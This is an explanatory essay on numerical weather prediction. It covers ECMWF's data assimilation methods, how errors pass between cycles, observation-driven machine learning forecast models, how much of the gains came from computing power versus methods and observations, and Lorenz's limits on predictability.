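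The 1997 version of 4D-Var used the same background error statistics in all weather. In the early 2010s ECMWF began estimating them for each day's weather with a hybrid method. It takes them from the ensemble of altered analyses that also supplies starting states for its ensemble forecasts. Where the analyses disagree, the background is less certain and observations get more weight. In the one-town example, if the background's typical error rises from 1 degree to 2 on a stormy day, the weights become equal and the analysis moves from 12.6 to 13.5 degrees. For Tropical Cyclone Aere in 2011, the daily estimates allowed observations from land stations in the Philippines to correct the estimated pressure over the sea north-east of the storm, which improved the estimate of the storm's position.

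The hybrid method and better observation operators for rain, snow and ice helped ECMWF use more radiances from cloudy and rainy areas. The ensemble of analyses is also the part of ECMWF's assimilation that needs the most computing. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that assimilation takes about 40% of the centre's operational computing. A version of the ensemble that runs the altered analyses on a coarser grid, and starts them from a partial solution to the main analysis, needs about 30% less computing and gives better results.

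The steps of the 4D-Var search must run in sequence, so adding chips helps less than it does for an ensemble. ECMWF now saves time another way, by adding new observations while the search is running instead of waiting for all the data before starting. It considers this change the main reason its forecasts improved quickly between 2018 and 2020. Whether 4D-Var can run on kilometre grids is still unclear.

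### How the Southern Hemisphere caught up

In the early 1980s, ECMWF's three-day forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were only a little better than its five-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere. By 2003, forecasts for the two hemispheres were almost equally accurate, according to Simmons. The south is mostly ocean and had few balloons, ships or aircraft, so it had the most to gain from satellites.

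For its ERA-40 reanalysis, ECMWF analysed the observations from 1957 to 2002 and made ten-day forecasts from the results. It used the same system throughout, so changes in forecast skill come from the observations and from how predictable each year's weather was. Over Australia and New Zealand, the forecasts were poor in the 1950s and 1960s and improved a little in the mid-1970s with the first satellite soundings. They improved sharply at the end of 1978, when new satellite instruments, drifting buoys and more aircraft reports arrived for a worldwide weather experiment. Over the Northern Hemisphere, even in the earliest years, the anomaly correlation stayed above 60% until nearly day six.

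The gains came even though the balloon network shrank. The reanalysis had 45,478 balloon soundings for March 1958 and 36,312 for March 1997, about 20% fewer. Satellites, aircraft and buoys more than made up for the loss.

Better methods helped the southern hemisphere further. The upgrades in the table reduced one-day forecast errors almost twice as much there as in the northern hemisphere, and southern forecasts gained a day of range in three to four years. From 1998 to 2003, the typical difference between ECMWF's and the Met Office's analyses of the height of the 500 hPa level in the southern winter fell from 29.7 to 10.7 metres. Simmons argues that the two centres had not converged on the same mistakes, because their short-range forecast errors were not highly correlated. He estimated the remaining error of ECMWF's analyses at 4 to 5 metres, about half the error of a balloon measurement.

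### What one analysis passes on to the next

Each analysis starts from a forecast that started from the previous analysis, so errors pass from one to the next. Desroziers (2009), in *Objective validation of data assimilation systems*, describes the cycle with two equations, which in words are:

background error = M × previous analysis error + model error

analysis error = (1 − KH) × background error + K × observation error

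M is the effect of the forecast model, which amplifies most errors because the atmosphere is chaotic. K is the weight the analysis gives the difference between observation and background, 0.2 in the one-town example. New data therefore reduce the old error but add some error of their own.

A simple example shows the cycle's steady state. Gupta and colleagues estimate that forecast errors roughly double each day, which multiplies them by 1.41 and their variance by 2 in each 12-hour cycle. Assume a perfect model and an observation error variance of 1. If the background error variance is also 1, K is 0.5 and the analysis variance is 0.5. The model doubles it back to 1 by the next analysis, and the cycle repeats. An error from one particular day still fades, because each analysis halves it and the model then multiplies it by 1.41, leaving 71% after each cycle. After eight cycles, or four days,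 6% of the error is left, or 0.4% of its variance.

Experiments with a full weather model give a similar figure. Berre and Ménétrier (2018), in *Simulation and diagnosis of error contributions in DA cycling*, ran ensembles of 4D-Var analyses every six hours for two weeks of January 2017 with the global model of Météo-France, the French weather service. They introduced background errors only at the start of one set of runs, and added new observation errors at every step of another. The old errors died out over about four days while the new ones built up, and the total error from observations stayed about constant. Berre (2019), in *Simulation and diagnosis of observation, model and background error contributions*, also found old background errors negligible after four days.

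In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz estimate that a forecast uses only 4 to 5 days of past observations on average. Simmons had reached the same figure by comparing forecasts and analyses from ECMWF and the Met Office. He found that after 4 to 5 days of new observations, the differences between the analyses were almost unrelated to earlier differences between the forecasts.

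A forecast uses four to five days of observations, or some 240 to 300 million at 60 million a day. Last month's data contribute almost nothing directly, though centres still use them to estimate error statistics and improve models. When an instrument fails, most of its contribution to the forecast is gone within days.

### Why machines, methods and instruments had to improve together

In the one-town example, 12.6 degrees with an error variance of 0.8 is the best estimate the two sources allow, and a faster computer can't improve it. A second thermometer would reduce the variance to 0.67, and a forecast with half the error would reduce it to 0.24. Computing power improves the analysis mostly indirectly, by allowing forecasters to run a better model or use observations that the old method couldn't handle.

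Satellite radiances show how closely observations, assimilation methods and computing depend on one another. The instruments that arrived in late 1978 helped produce a large gain in the Southern Hemisphere in ERA-40, which used an assimilation method from two decades later. Most centres that used radiances before variational assimilation got little or nothing from them. Once ECMWF had a method that could use radiances directly, each new instrument and each improvement to the method brought a larger benefit. 4D-Var needed both faster computers and the incremental shortcut.

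The improvement in forecasts is hard to divide between computing power and better algorithms because new satellites also contribute, and their value depends on both. Rerunning forecasts for past years with one fixed system can isolate part of the effect of new observations, but ECMWF treats the result only as a first approximation.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Learned weather models need little compute to produce a forecast, but most still start from a conventional analysis. ECMWF's AIFS, for example, needs one just as the physics-based model does (Dance, 2025). The analysis also limits the information available to a learned model. The assimilation behind ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026), so a model trained on ERA5 gets no information from the rest. Operational analyses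 are also typically 6 to 12 hours old by the time anyone can use them, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026).

Google's WeatherNext 3 avoids part of the delay. It starts from a conventional analysis but also uses the twelve latest hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. The newest image is less than an hour old, so Google can issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six. The images mainly improve the first hours of the forecast, especially for rain.

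Other groups replace the assimilation with a neural network. HealDA, from the chip company NVIDIA and its partners, takes about 10 million measurements from the last 24 hours and produces a global analysis on a 100 km grid in under a second on one GPU. ECMWF's ensemble of analyses takes about an hour on some 1,800 computer nodes. Gupta and colleagues fed HealDA's analyses to three learned forecast models without retraining them. The forecasts lost between 12 and 24 hours of lead time compared with those started from ERA5. Errors grew at the same rate from both starting points, so the loss came from the analysis. HealDA's height for the 500 hPa level typically differed from ERA5's by about 5 metres, twice the difference for ECMWF's operational analysis. Three other learned systems differed by 6 to 10 metres.

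Much of HealDA's error comes from overfitting, meaning that the network does worse on new cases than on its training data. Each moment provides only one example of the whole globe's weather, and twenty years of data contain only about 7,300 days. Gupta and colleagues think more training data is the best remedy. They also warn that some published comparisons are unreliable, because small choices in scoring can shift results by 12 to 24 hours, and 24 hours is as large as a decade of ordinary progress. For example, scoring each system against its own analysis favours whichever analysis is blurrier.

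ECMWF's GraphDOP uses no analyses, reanalyses or physical equations. It learns to predict the next 12 hours of observations from the previous 12 hours of raw observations. *An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made this way. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022 in the Northern Hemisphere. GraphDOP's error for temperature near the ground started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model, and stayed lower until day 4. Its forecasts of wind near the ground were better out to day 10. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which GraphDOP's errors grew faster. GraphDOP does worse in winter months, which the team attributes to harder weather and a lack of data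 such as snow observations.

A related model, AIFS-DOP, reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* reports that the model's upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's when compared at the same resolution. For some surface variables, its accuracy fell between that of ERA5 and ERA5's predecessor. It made hurricanes too weak, as is normal on a 112 km grid, and made very dry air too humid.

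GraphDOP starts each analysis or forecast from 12 hours of data, HealDA from 24 and AIFS-DOP from 30. Conventional assimilation draws on four to five days of data, because each background carries older information forward. Craig and Selz conclude that a system working from observations needs either that much data or a similar way to carry information forward. Gupta and colleagues gave HealDA a background, but this improved its initial conditions by only about 10%, not enough to match ERA5. ECMWF plans to cycle a background through GraphDOP so that it can use older information.

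## How much of the gain came from compute

Forecasts gained about half a day of range for each tenfold increase in computing power, but instruments and methods also improved over the same period. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tries to measure how much of the improvement came from computers. It compares the errors of US temperature forecasts since the 1970s with the computing capacity of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US weather service.

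### A third of a degree per tenfold increase

The team scored forecasts of each day's highest and lowest temperature by the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. For three-day forecasts it fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. NOAA's capacity C, in billions of operations per second, grew by about 51% a year. The best-fitting straight line is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀ C

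Each tenfold increase in capacity goes with about a third of a degree less error. The reduction is similar for forecasts four to seven days ahead, between 0.30 and 0.36 degrees. Capacity explains 94% of the variation in the three-day error and 73% in the seven-day error.

These figures are consistent. Compute growth of 51% a year is 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 8.1 orders over 45 years. At 0.33 degrees per order, the error should have fallen by 2.7 degrees, and it fell by 2.8. This checks the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether compute explains the fall, because the team fitted the line to the same errors.

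Thompson and colleagues did the same for four other fields:

| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Temperature error | 0.30 °F less | 73% | 18 |
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
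| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Share of successful wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Elo ratings measure playing strength from the results of games. The chess figure is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, used to plan their hardware. In Go, computing power explains only half of the variation, and a new search method improved the programs considerably in 2006. The protein result has the weakest support, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to work out the compute.

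### Two series that rise together

The 94% is the share of the variation in the errors that a straight line explains. It would equal the share of the improvement that computers caused only if nothing else had changed along with them. NOAA's computing capacity grew so steadily that the calendar year explains 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that also rose steadily, such as the amount of satellite data, would fit the errors nearly as well.

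A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, by testing whether errors fell more in the steps in which computing power rose more. Thompson and colleagues did this in an appendix. For three-day forecasts, the slope shrank from 0.33 to 0.21 degrees, and computing power explained 37% of the changes. Applied to the whole period, the smaller slope accounts for 1.7 of the 2.8 degrees. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the slopes were between 0.06 and 0.17, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gain fell from 242 points to 93 in chess, and from 246 to 209 in Go. The team points out that the test is harsh, because modellers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

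The measure of computing is also indirect, because C is the capacity of NOAA's whole system, not the number of operations behind each forecast. People who work with these systems told the team that the time allowed for a forecast had hardly changed, so capacity and operations per forecast should have grown together. But at ECMWF, ensembles went from using no computing before 1992 to using most of it, and they improve estimates of the odds of a rare storm much more than they reduce the average error of a three-day temperature forecast.

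Thompson and colleagues credit the gains to computing power together with "the algorithms needed to harness it". We therefore can't tell from their percentages how much the forecasts of 1972 would have improved with faster computers and the same methods.

They defend the causal claim with two arguments from outside the statistics. First, forecasting centres run controlled tests. To find out whether a machine twice as fast would help, NOAA can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, and it uses the results to ask for funding. Second, owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, when they could have spent less as prices fell if more computing had brought no benefit.

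Both arguments are good evidence that more computing improves forecasts, but neither shows how much it improved them over 45 years. A two-hour test measures the effect of the next doubling of computing, with a method that is ready to use it. Budgets also pay for products that the temperature score doesn't measure.

In one case, the paper has both a controlled test and a historical trend, and the controlled test shows a much smaller gain from compute. Rosetta@home, a project that spreads protein-folding calculations over tens of thousands of computers, ran the same program with different amounts of compute. According to the fitted coefficients, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score on the hardest proteins by 0.3 points out of 100. The paper's text puts the gain at 3%, which doesn't match the coefficients. The historical comparison, which covers the same kind of protein, shows a gain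 of 6.7 points, more than twice either figure. Most of the historical gain probably came from newer methods that also used more compute.

### Linear gains from exponential compute

The paper's broader claim is that steady gains need exponentially growing compute. To improve its forecasts by a third of a degree, NOAA needed a tenfold increase in compute in the 1970s and another in the 2010s, although the second increase was millions of times larger in absolute terms.

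A power law fits the weather data about as well as a straight line does. Thompson and colleagues also fitted the logarithm of the three-day error and got an exponent of 0.0355, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 8% of the remaining error. Over 8.1 orders of magnitude, that reduces the error from 5.8 degrees to 3.0, as observed. The power law explains 92% of the variation and the straight line 94%, too close to choose between them on past data. After nine more tenfold increases, the power law would still leave an error of 1.4 degrees, while the straight line would reach zero. No forecast can be free of error, so the straight line must flatten at some point.

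An exponent of 0.0355 means that halving the error takes about 300 million times as much compute. Economists estimate the same exponent at between 0.25 and 0.4 for ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. Computing contributed so much despite its low exponent only because the amount of it grew so fast.

Whether gains look linear also depends on the unit. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with 400 points corresponding to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute multiplies a chess program's odds by four, so the odds grow as compute to the power of 0.6. Days of forecast range behave similarly, because forecast errors grow roughly exponentially at first. If errors double every day, an extra half-day of range is equivalent to a 29% smaller starting error, so a constant half-day per tenfold increase in compute is a constant percentage cut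 in the starting error. Degrees of temperature are not a logarithmic unit, and measured in degrees the returns are slow.

Forecasters could afford slow returns because computing became cheaper almost as fast as their use of it grew. If prices stop falling, each further third of a degree of accuracy will cost ten times as much as the one before. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, which could justify a few more such steps but not many.

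### Forecasts from a frozen system

Reforecasts separate the causes differently, by running one fixed system on past dates so that only the observations and the weather change from year to year.

*Operational global reanalysis* (Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues, 2018) compared ECMWF's operational forecasts with reforecasts from ERA5, which uses the same 2016 system for every year. According to Craig and Selz's reading of that comparison, the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the Northern Hemisphere falls below 80% grew by 1.1 days for the operational forecasts and by 0.3 days for the reforecasts from 2002 to 2018. By this measure, about a quarter of the improvement came from observations and the rest from changes to the forecasting system.

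An older frozen system gives a similar result. ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5, uses ECMWF's 2006 system on an 80 km grid. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) reports that the anomaly correlation of ERA-Interim's six-day forecasts rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade from 2001. The operational score rose by about 7.5 points per decade, so observations accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

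The estimates have errors in both directions. *AIFS* (2024), ECMWF's paper on its learned weather model, attributes changes in ERA5's skill mostly to the weather, so part of the 0.3 days may be due to the weather too. But a frozen system can't use instruments introduced after it was designed. Hersbach and colleagues note that the number of observations ERA-Interim could take in was declining, which would hide some of the benefit of newer satellites.

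*UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) describes reforecasts for 1979 to 2024 from GraphCast, a learned weather model. Their two-day errors show no significant trend. This is only weak evidence that observations contributed almost nothing, because GraphCast had trained on the weather of most of those years, and a model tends to do better on cases it has already seen.

Reforecasts can also show how much skill a newer system gains from the same observations. Hersbach and colleagues report that ERA5's forecasts have up to a day more skill than ERA-Interim's. ERA5 uses methods developed over another decade, but it also has a finer grid, 31 km instead of 80 km. By the cube rule, the finer grid takes 17 times as much computing, so the gain comes from both methods and compute.

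### The pause that ECMWF examined in 2013

From the end of 2009, the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's six-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere stayed flat for more than three years. ECMWF had introduced several upgrades in that time, including a 16 km grid in January 2010, and each had outperformed the previous version in testing. Thorpe and his co-authors asked whether forecast skill had reached a plateau.

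They found that the score depends on the weather as well as on the forecast. If a model's departures from normal are about as large as the atmosphere's, then

anomaly correlation ≈ 1 − RMSE² / (2 × A²)

Here A is the activity, the typical size of the departures. With typical values of 53 metres for the RMSE and 94 metres for the activity, the correlation is 84%. If the activity rises to 100 metres and the RMSE stays the same, the correlation rises to 86%. At 7.5 points per decade, that increase equals about two and a half years of progress, even though the forecasts haven't improved.

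Something like this happened at the start of the pause. In the winter of 2009–10 and again in December 2010, pressure was persistently high over the Arctic and low in the middle latitudes. Activity was unusually high, and so were the scores of the frozen ERA-Interim system. When the weather returned to normal, real improvements in the operational forecasts only offset the drop in scores. Meanwhile, the RMSE of the operational forecasts mostly kept falling, and their lead over ERA-Interim kept growing. The article calls the idea of a pause "probably erroneous".

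In 2013, a plot of anomaly correlation against computing power would have shown three years with no return. Swings of this size also help explain why Thompson and colleagues found so little when they compared step-by-step changes at longer lead times, since one unusual winter can outweigh the effect of a new computer. ECMWF later measured how much of the variation a frozen system can account for. For five-day forecasts of near-surface temperature, ERA-Interim accounted for 80% of the day-to-day variance in the operational forecast's errors, and ERA5 for 88%.

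### Old weather with modern systems

Reruns of older weather show how much earlier forecasters could have got out of the observations they had. Bengtsson (1999), in *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction*, compared the anomaly correlations of American five-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere:

| Forecasting system | 1972 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
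| The system of that year | 45% | 55% | 80% |
| The system of 1995 | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Forecasts improved by 35 points between 1972 and 1990. If the 1995 system had been used throughout, they would have improved by only 10, so observations account for about 29% of the gain, close to the quarter that Craig and Selz found for a later period. ECMWF's reruns for 1979 to 1993 showed no improvement from observations, while its operational forecasts gained about a day. Bengtsson concluded that the gains after 1979 came from the forecasting system, including better use of the data.

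*Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) cites reruns of Northern Hemisphere forecasts from 1950 to 1970 in which modern systems extended the useful range by about two days. The balloons and weather stations of the time had collected information that forecasters could not yet use. The reruns don't show whether slow computers or poor methods were the obstacle, because modern systems have both faster computers and better methods.

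Observations mattered far more in the Southern Hemisphere. Bengtsson and colleagues removed parts of the modern observing network and made 360 seven-day forecasts from each version. For the winter of 1990–91, removing the satellites shortened the range of northern forecasts by about 6 hours, while removing balloons and aircraft shortened it by about 24. In the south, forecasts without satellites started with an error as large as the full system's forecasts had after three and a half days. The estimate of a quarter therefore applies only to the north.

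Comparing the hemispheres also helps separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements, because the same global model on the same computer forecasts both. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) reports that ECMWF's forecasts gained about a day in ten years in the north and a day in three years in the south. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, that is half a day per tenfold increase in the north and about 1.7 days in the south. The gain from a given increase in computing therefore depended heavily on what else was improving, which in the south was mainly the use of satellite data.

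### Adding up the upgrades

Controlled trials are stronger evidence than any trend. Before ECMWF introduces an upgrade, it runs the old and new versions on the same weather and measures the difference in error. Simmons and Hollingsworth added up the differences from trials between November 1997 and November 2000 and compared the total with the improvement that followed. Over four years, the one-day error in the height of the 500 hPa level fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the north and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the south. The total from the trials almost exactly matched these falls, so little of the improvement came from weather that was easier to forecast.

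This shows that the upgrades caused the gains, but not how much of the gains came from compute. Finer grids accounted for only a small part of the total gain in Simmons's later list, and 4D-Var, which started the run of improvements, needed a new method as well as a bigger computer.

### Model error and starting error

Another group of studies asks how much of a forecast's error comes from the model and how much from the initial conditions. Many of them use a formula for the growth of the mean squared error E:

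dE/dt = (aE + S) × (1 − E/E∞)

The term aE represents the growth of existing errors, S is the error that the model's own faults add each day, and E∞ is the maximum error, reached when the forecast is no better than a random weather map. Researchers fit the constants to the errors of real forecasts at different lead times.

Bengtsson estimated that S fell from 18² to 12² square metres a day between the winters of 1980–81 and 1987, using a growth rate that doubles E every 1.25 days. More recent estimates of the growth of small errors are faster. For illustration, with a starting error of 10 metres and no ceiling, the error after three days is 55 metres with the 1980–81 model and 40 metres with the 1987 model. Halving the starting value of E reduces the three-day error only from 55 to 52 metres with the older model, and from 40 to 37 metres with the newer one, a slightly larger gain.

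*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) applied this kind of analysis to 30 years of ECMWF forecasts. It found that most of the reduction in error came from a better model, with a large contribution from the initial conditions around 2000. More observations contributed less. The paper notes that its frozen comparison covered only the satellite era and that its analysis covered only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics. However, *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the full study as having found similar contributions from the model and the initial conditions.

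In one experiment, researchers ran an American research model from ECMWF's initial conditions and from those of the US weather service, every fifth day for a year, and compared the results with each centre's own forecasts. To avoid favouring any of the forecasts, they scored them all against the Met Office's analyses. At five to seven days, ECMWF's own forecasts and those of the American model started from ECMWF's initial conditions were about equally good, and both were significantly better than the two sets started from American initial conditions. So ECMWF's lead in 2015–16 came mainly from its initial conditions. However, the experiment compared only two centres at one time, and better initial conditions depend partly on a better model, because they are made by combining observations with a short forecast from the model.

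Simulations avoid some of these difficulties because the true weather is known exactly. *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting* (Privé and Errico, 2013) used a long run of ECMWF's model in place of the real atmosphere. Privé and Errico calculated what each instrument would have measured in it, gave those values to NASA's assimilation system and forecast the simulated weather with NASA's model. For July, they compared forecasts made with a realistic observing network, the same network without added measurement errors, and a nearly ideal network of error-free balloons at every second grid point. They then used NASA's own model as the atmosphere, which eliminates model error.

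The nearly ideal observing network extended forecasts by at most 24 to 36 hours, because model errors cancelled the benefit of more accurate starting conditions within a day or two. Removing model error extended forecasts by about two days outside the tropics and more than three in the tropics. Removing only measurement errors made almost no difference after the first day when the model was imperfect, but it added about 12 hours when the model was perfect. The benefit of better observations therefore depends on how good the model is, so any split of the total gain between the two depends on which improves first.

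In these simulations, "model error" means the difference between two weather models, which may not resemble the difference between a model and the real atmosphere. Craig and Selz changed the size of the starting errors in a different model and reached the opposite ranking, finding that today's forecasts have more to gain from better initial conditions than from a better model.

Neither ranking shows how much of the gain came from compute, because compute and better methods each reduce both S and the starting error. A finer grid, which takes more compute, reduces S, as does a better formula for clouds, while a faster computer and a better assimilation method both reduce the starting error.

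### The experiment that would separate compute from algorithms

A clean test would run an old and a new forecasting system, each with an old and a new computing budget, on the same observations and dates. Suppose the old code gives useful forecasts for 5 days with the old budget and 5.5 with the new one, while the new code gives them for 6 days with the old budget and 7 with the new one. Compute alone then adds half a day, and better code alone adds one day. The remaining half-day appears only when a centre has both, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

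Chess programs have gained from both better software and faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern hardware.

The test is harder to do for weather. Old code may perform badly on a fine grid because its formulas for clouds and turbulence were written for coarse cells, and a modern assimilation system may be too slow for an old computing budget. But ECMWF already has something close to one half of the experiment. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational forecasts of 2016 use the same version of the model, with ERA5 on a 31 km grid and the operational forecasts on a 9 km grid. By the cube rule, the 9 km grid takes about 41 times as much computing. Comparing their forecasts for the same dates in 2016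 would show roughly how much the extra computing improved them. The comparison would be imperfect because ERA5's assimilation uses six more hours of data and a coarser grid.

Tests of a new method at a nearly fixed computing budget are easier to find. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based model with a version that steers its large-scale patterns towards a learned model's forecast. For forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, steering added up to 12–18 hours of skill outside the tropics and up to a day and a half in the tropics. At the historical rate of half a day of skill per tenfold increase in computing, a gain of 12 to 18 hours would have taken 10 to 30 times as much computing. This comparison leaves out the computing used to train the learned model and to produce the reanalysis it learned from.

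Even without the full experiment, the evidence sets rough bounds on compute's share of the gain in the Northern Hemisphere. Results from frozen systems attribute 20% to 30% of the gain to observations, which leaves 70% to 80% for compute and methods together. Compute's share could be that high only if better methods had achieved nothing without more compute, which the chess and steering results make very unlikely. The 94% for US temperatures is above this ceiling, probably because the line also includes the effect of new satellites. At the low end, the 2016 grid upgrade gained just under three hours per tenfold increase in computing, about a quarter of the long-run rate, but this excludes the gains from using compute for ensembles and data assimilation.

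For a projection, half a day per tenfold increase in computing is the right rate only if methods and observations keep improving as fast as they did before. If neither improves and the extra computing is spent on finer grids, three hours is the better guide.

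## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Whether forecasts can keep gaining range depends on how errors in the initial conditions grow. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave two different answers. In his 1963 paper, small errors double at a steady rate, so forecasters can always gain more range by measuring the atmosphere more accurately. In his 1969 paper, errors in small features grow so fast that even near-perfect measurements can't extend the range past a fixed limit. People call both ideas the butterfly effect, but specialists now often use the name only for the 1969 one.

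### Errors that double at a steady rate

The 1963 argument applies to any chaotic system, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially until the outcomes have nothing in common. Let e be the starting error, T the time it takes to double, and E the typical difference between two weather maps picked at random. The forecast becomes worthless after

time = T × log₂(E / e)

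Suppose that errors double once a day, as Gupta and colleagues estimate. If the starting error is 1/256 of E, the forecast lasts eight days, because 256 is 2 to the power 8. A starting error of one millionth of E would give 20 days. The formula has no upper limit, but each extra day requires measurements twice as accurate, so a tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days, however accurate the measurements already are.

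### How small scales set a limit

Lorenz added in 1969 that small weather features change faster than large ones. If a forecast puts a thunderstorm in the wrong place, its predictions of nearby thunderstorms will be wrong within hours. The error then spreads to the larger weather systems around them, and eventually to the largest patterns on the globe. Measuring finer details delays this only for as long as those details stay predictable, and finer details stay predictable for less time.

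For illustration, suppose errors take five days to spread to the largest patterns from features half their size. Suppose also that each further halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The next steps down then take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.25 days and so on, and the total is a geometric series:

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Forecasters who knew the atmosphere perfectly down to an eighth of the largest size could predict the weather 10.1 days ahead. Perfect knowledge down to a sixty-fourth would extend this to 12.7 days, and perfect knowledge at every size would extend it to 13.5. The five-day length of the slowest step is an assumption that makes the total about two weeks. The theory gives only the ratio of the limit to the slowest step, which is 2.7.

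The factor of 0.63 comes from the way the wind's energy divides among features of different sizes. Let k be the number of waves of a given size that fit around the globe, and let the energy fall off as k^(−p). The wind speed at that size is then proportional to the square root of k × k^(−p). A feature changes in roughly the time the wind takes to cross it, which is its size, 1/k, divided by that speed:

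time ∝ k^(−(3 − p)/2)

With p = 5/3, doubling k multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3). With p = 3 the exponent is zero, so every step takes the same time. The series becomes 5 + 5 + 5 + ..., which has no finite total, so better measurements would extend forecasts without limit. The total is also infinite for any p above 3. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) gives p as about 3 for large weather systems and about 5/3 for features of a few hundred kilometres or less. In Lorenz's theory, then, the limit exists only because of the smaller features.

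The theory describes an idealised turbulent fluid. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) says it remains unclear how such results relate to the real atmosphere. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) points out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the instability that produces midlatitude storms. The paper traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report, which extrapolated from an early global model whose errors doubled every five days. Today's estimates come from much better models.

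### Testing the limit with twin forecasts

Researchers estimate the limit by running one model several times from almost identical starting states. The runs share the model's faults, so they differ only because of their starting states. The limit is the point at which the runs differ from one another as much as weather maps picked at random do.

Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's 9 km model to run ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of runs, the members' starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses, and in the other by a tenth of that. The wind differences between members stopped growing after 10 to 12 days with present-day uncertainty and after 14 to 15 days with a tenth of it. The anomaly correlation fell to 60% at about day 10 with present-day uncertainty and between days 13 and 15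 with a tenth of it.

One of their cases, a cold spell in early January 2016, illustrates this kind of limit. Northern Europe was more than 5 degrees colder than normal. ECMWF's model, started 15 days earlier, did not predict the cold. Another run, whose starting state differed from the first run's by a tenth of the real uncertainty in that state, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States.

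The team fitted the growth of the differences with an equation of the same form as the one for model error and starting error in the previous section:

dε/dt = (aε + b) × (1 − ε)

Here ε is the variance among the runs as a share of its maximum, and a is the growth rate of large-scale errors. Model error can't contribute to b, so b stands for the error that small features keep passing up to larger scales. As the starting error shrinks, the forecast range grows without limit if b is zero, which is Lorenz's 1963 result, but stays finite if b is above zero. With the starting variance set to one ten-billionth of the maximum, the fitted equation gives almost the same curve as the one for a tenth of today's uncertainty.

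They also ran an American model at 3 km, fine enough for thunderstorms, though they had enough computing time for only one pair of ten-day runs. The differences between the two runs grew much as they had in ECMWF's model. Žagar and Szunyogh, two other atmospheric scientists, questioned the method, partly because it ignores model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error has no bearing on an intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. They are right about the definition, but a twin experiment still measures how predictable the model's weather is. If errors grow faster in real thunderstorms than in the model, the true limit is shorter than the experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say their estimate may be optimistic.

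Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, covered more dates with a coarser model. They ran ICON on a 40 km grid from 12 dates spread over a year, with five ensemble members per date, and scaled the starting differences from 100% of present uncertainty down to 0.1%. They also randomly varied the formula for thunderstorms. With a fixed formula, forecasts lasted 5–10% longer, but only when the starting differences were small.

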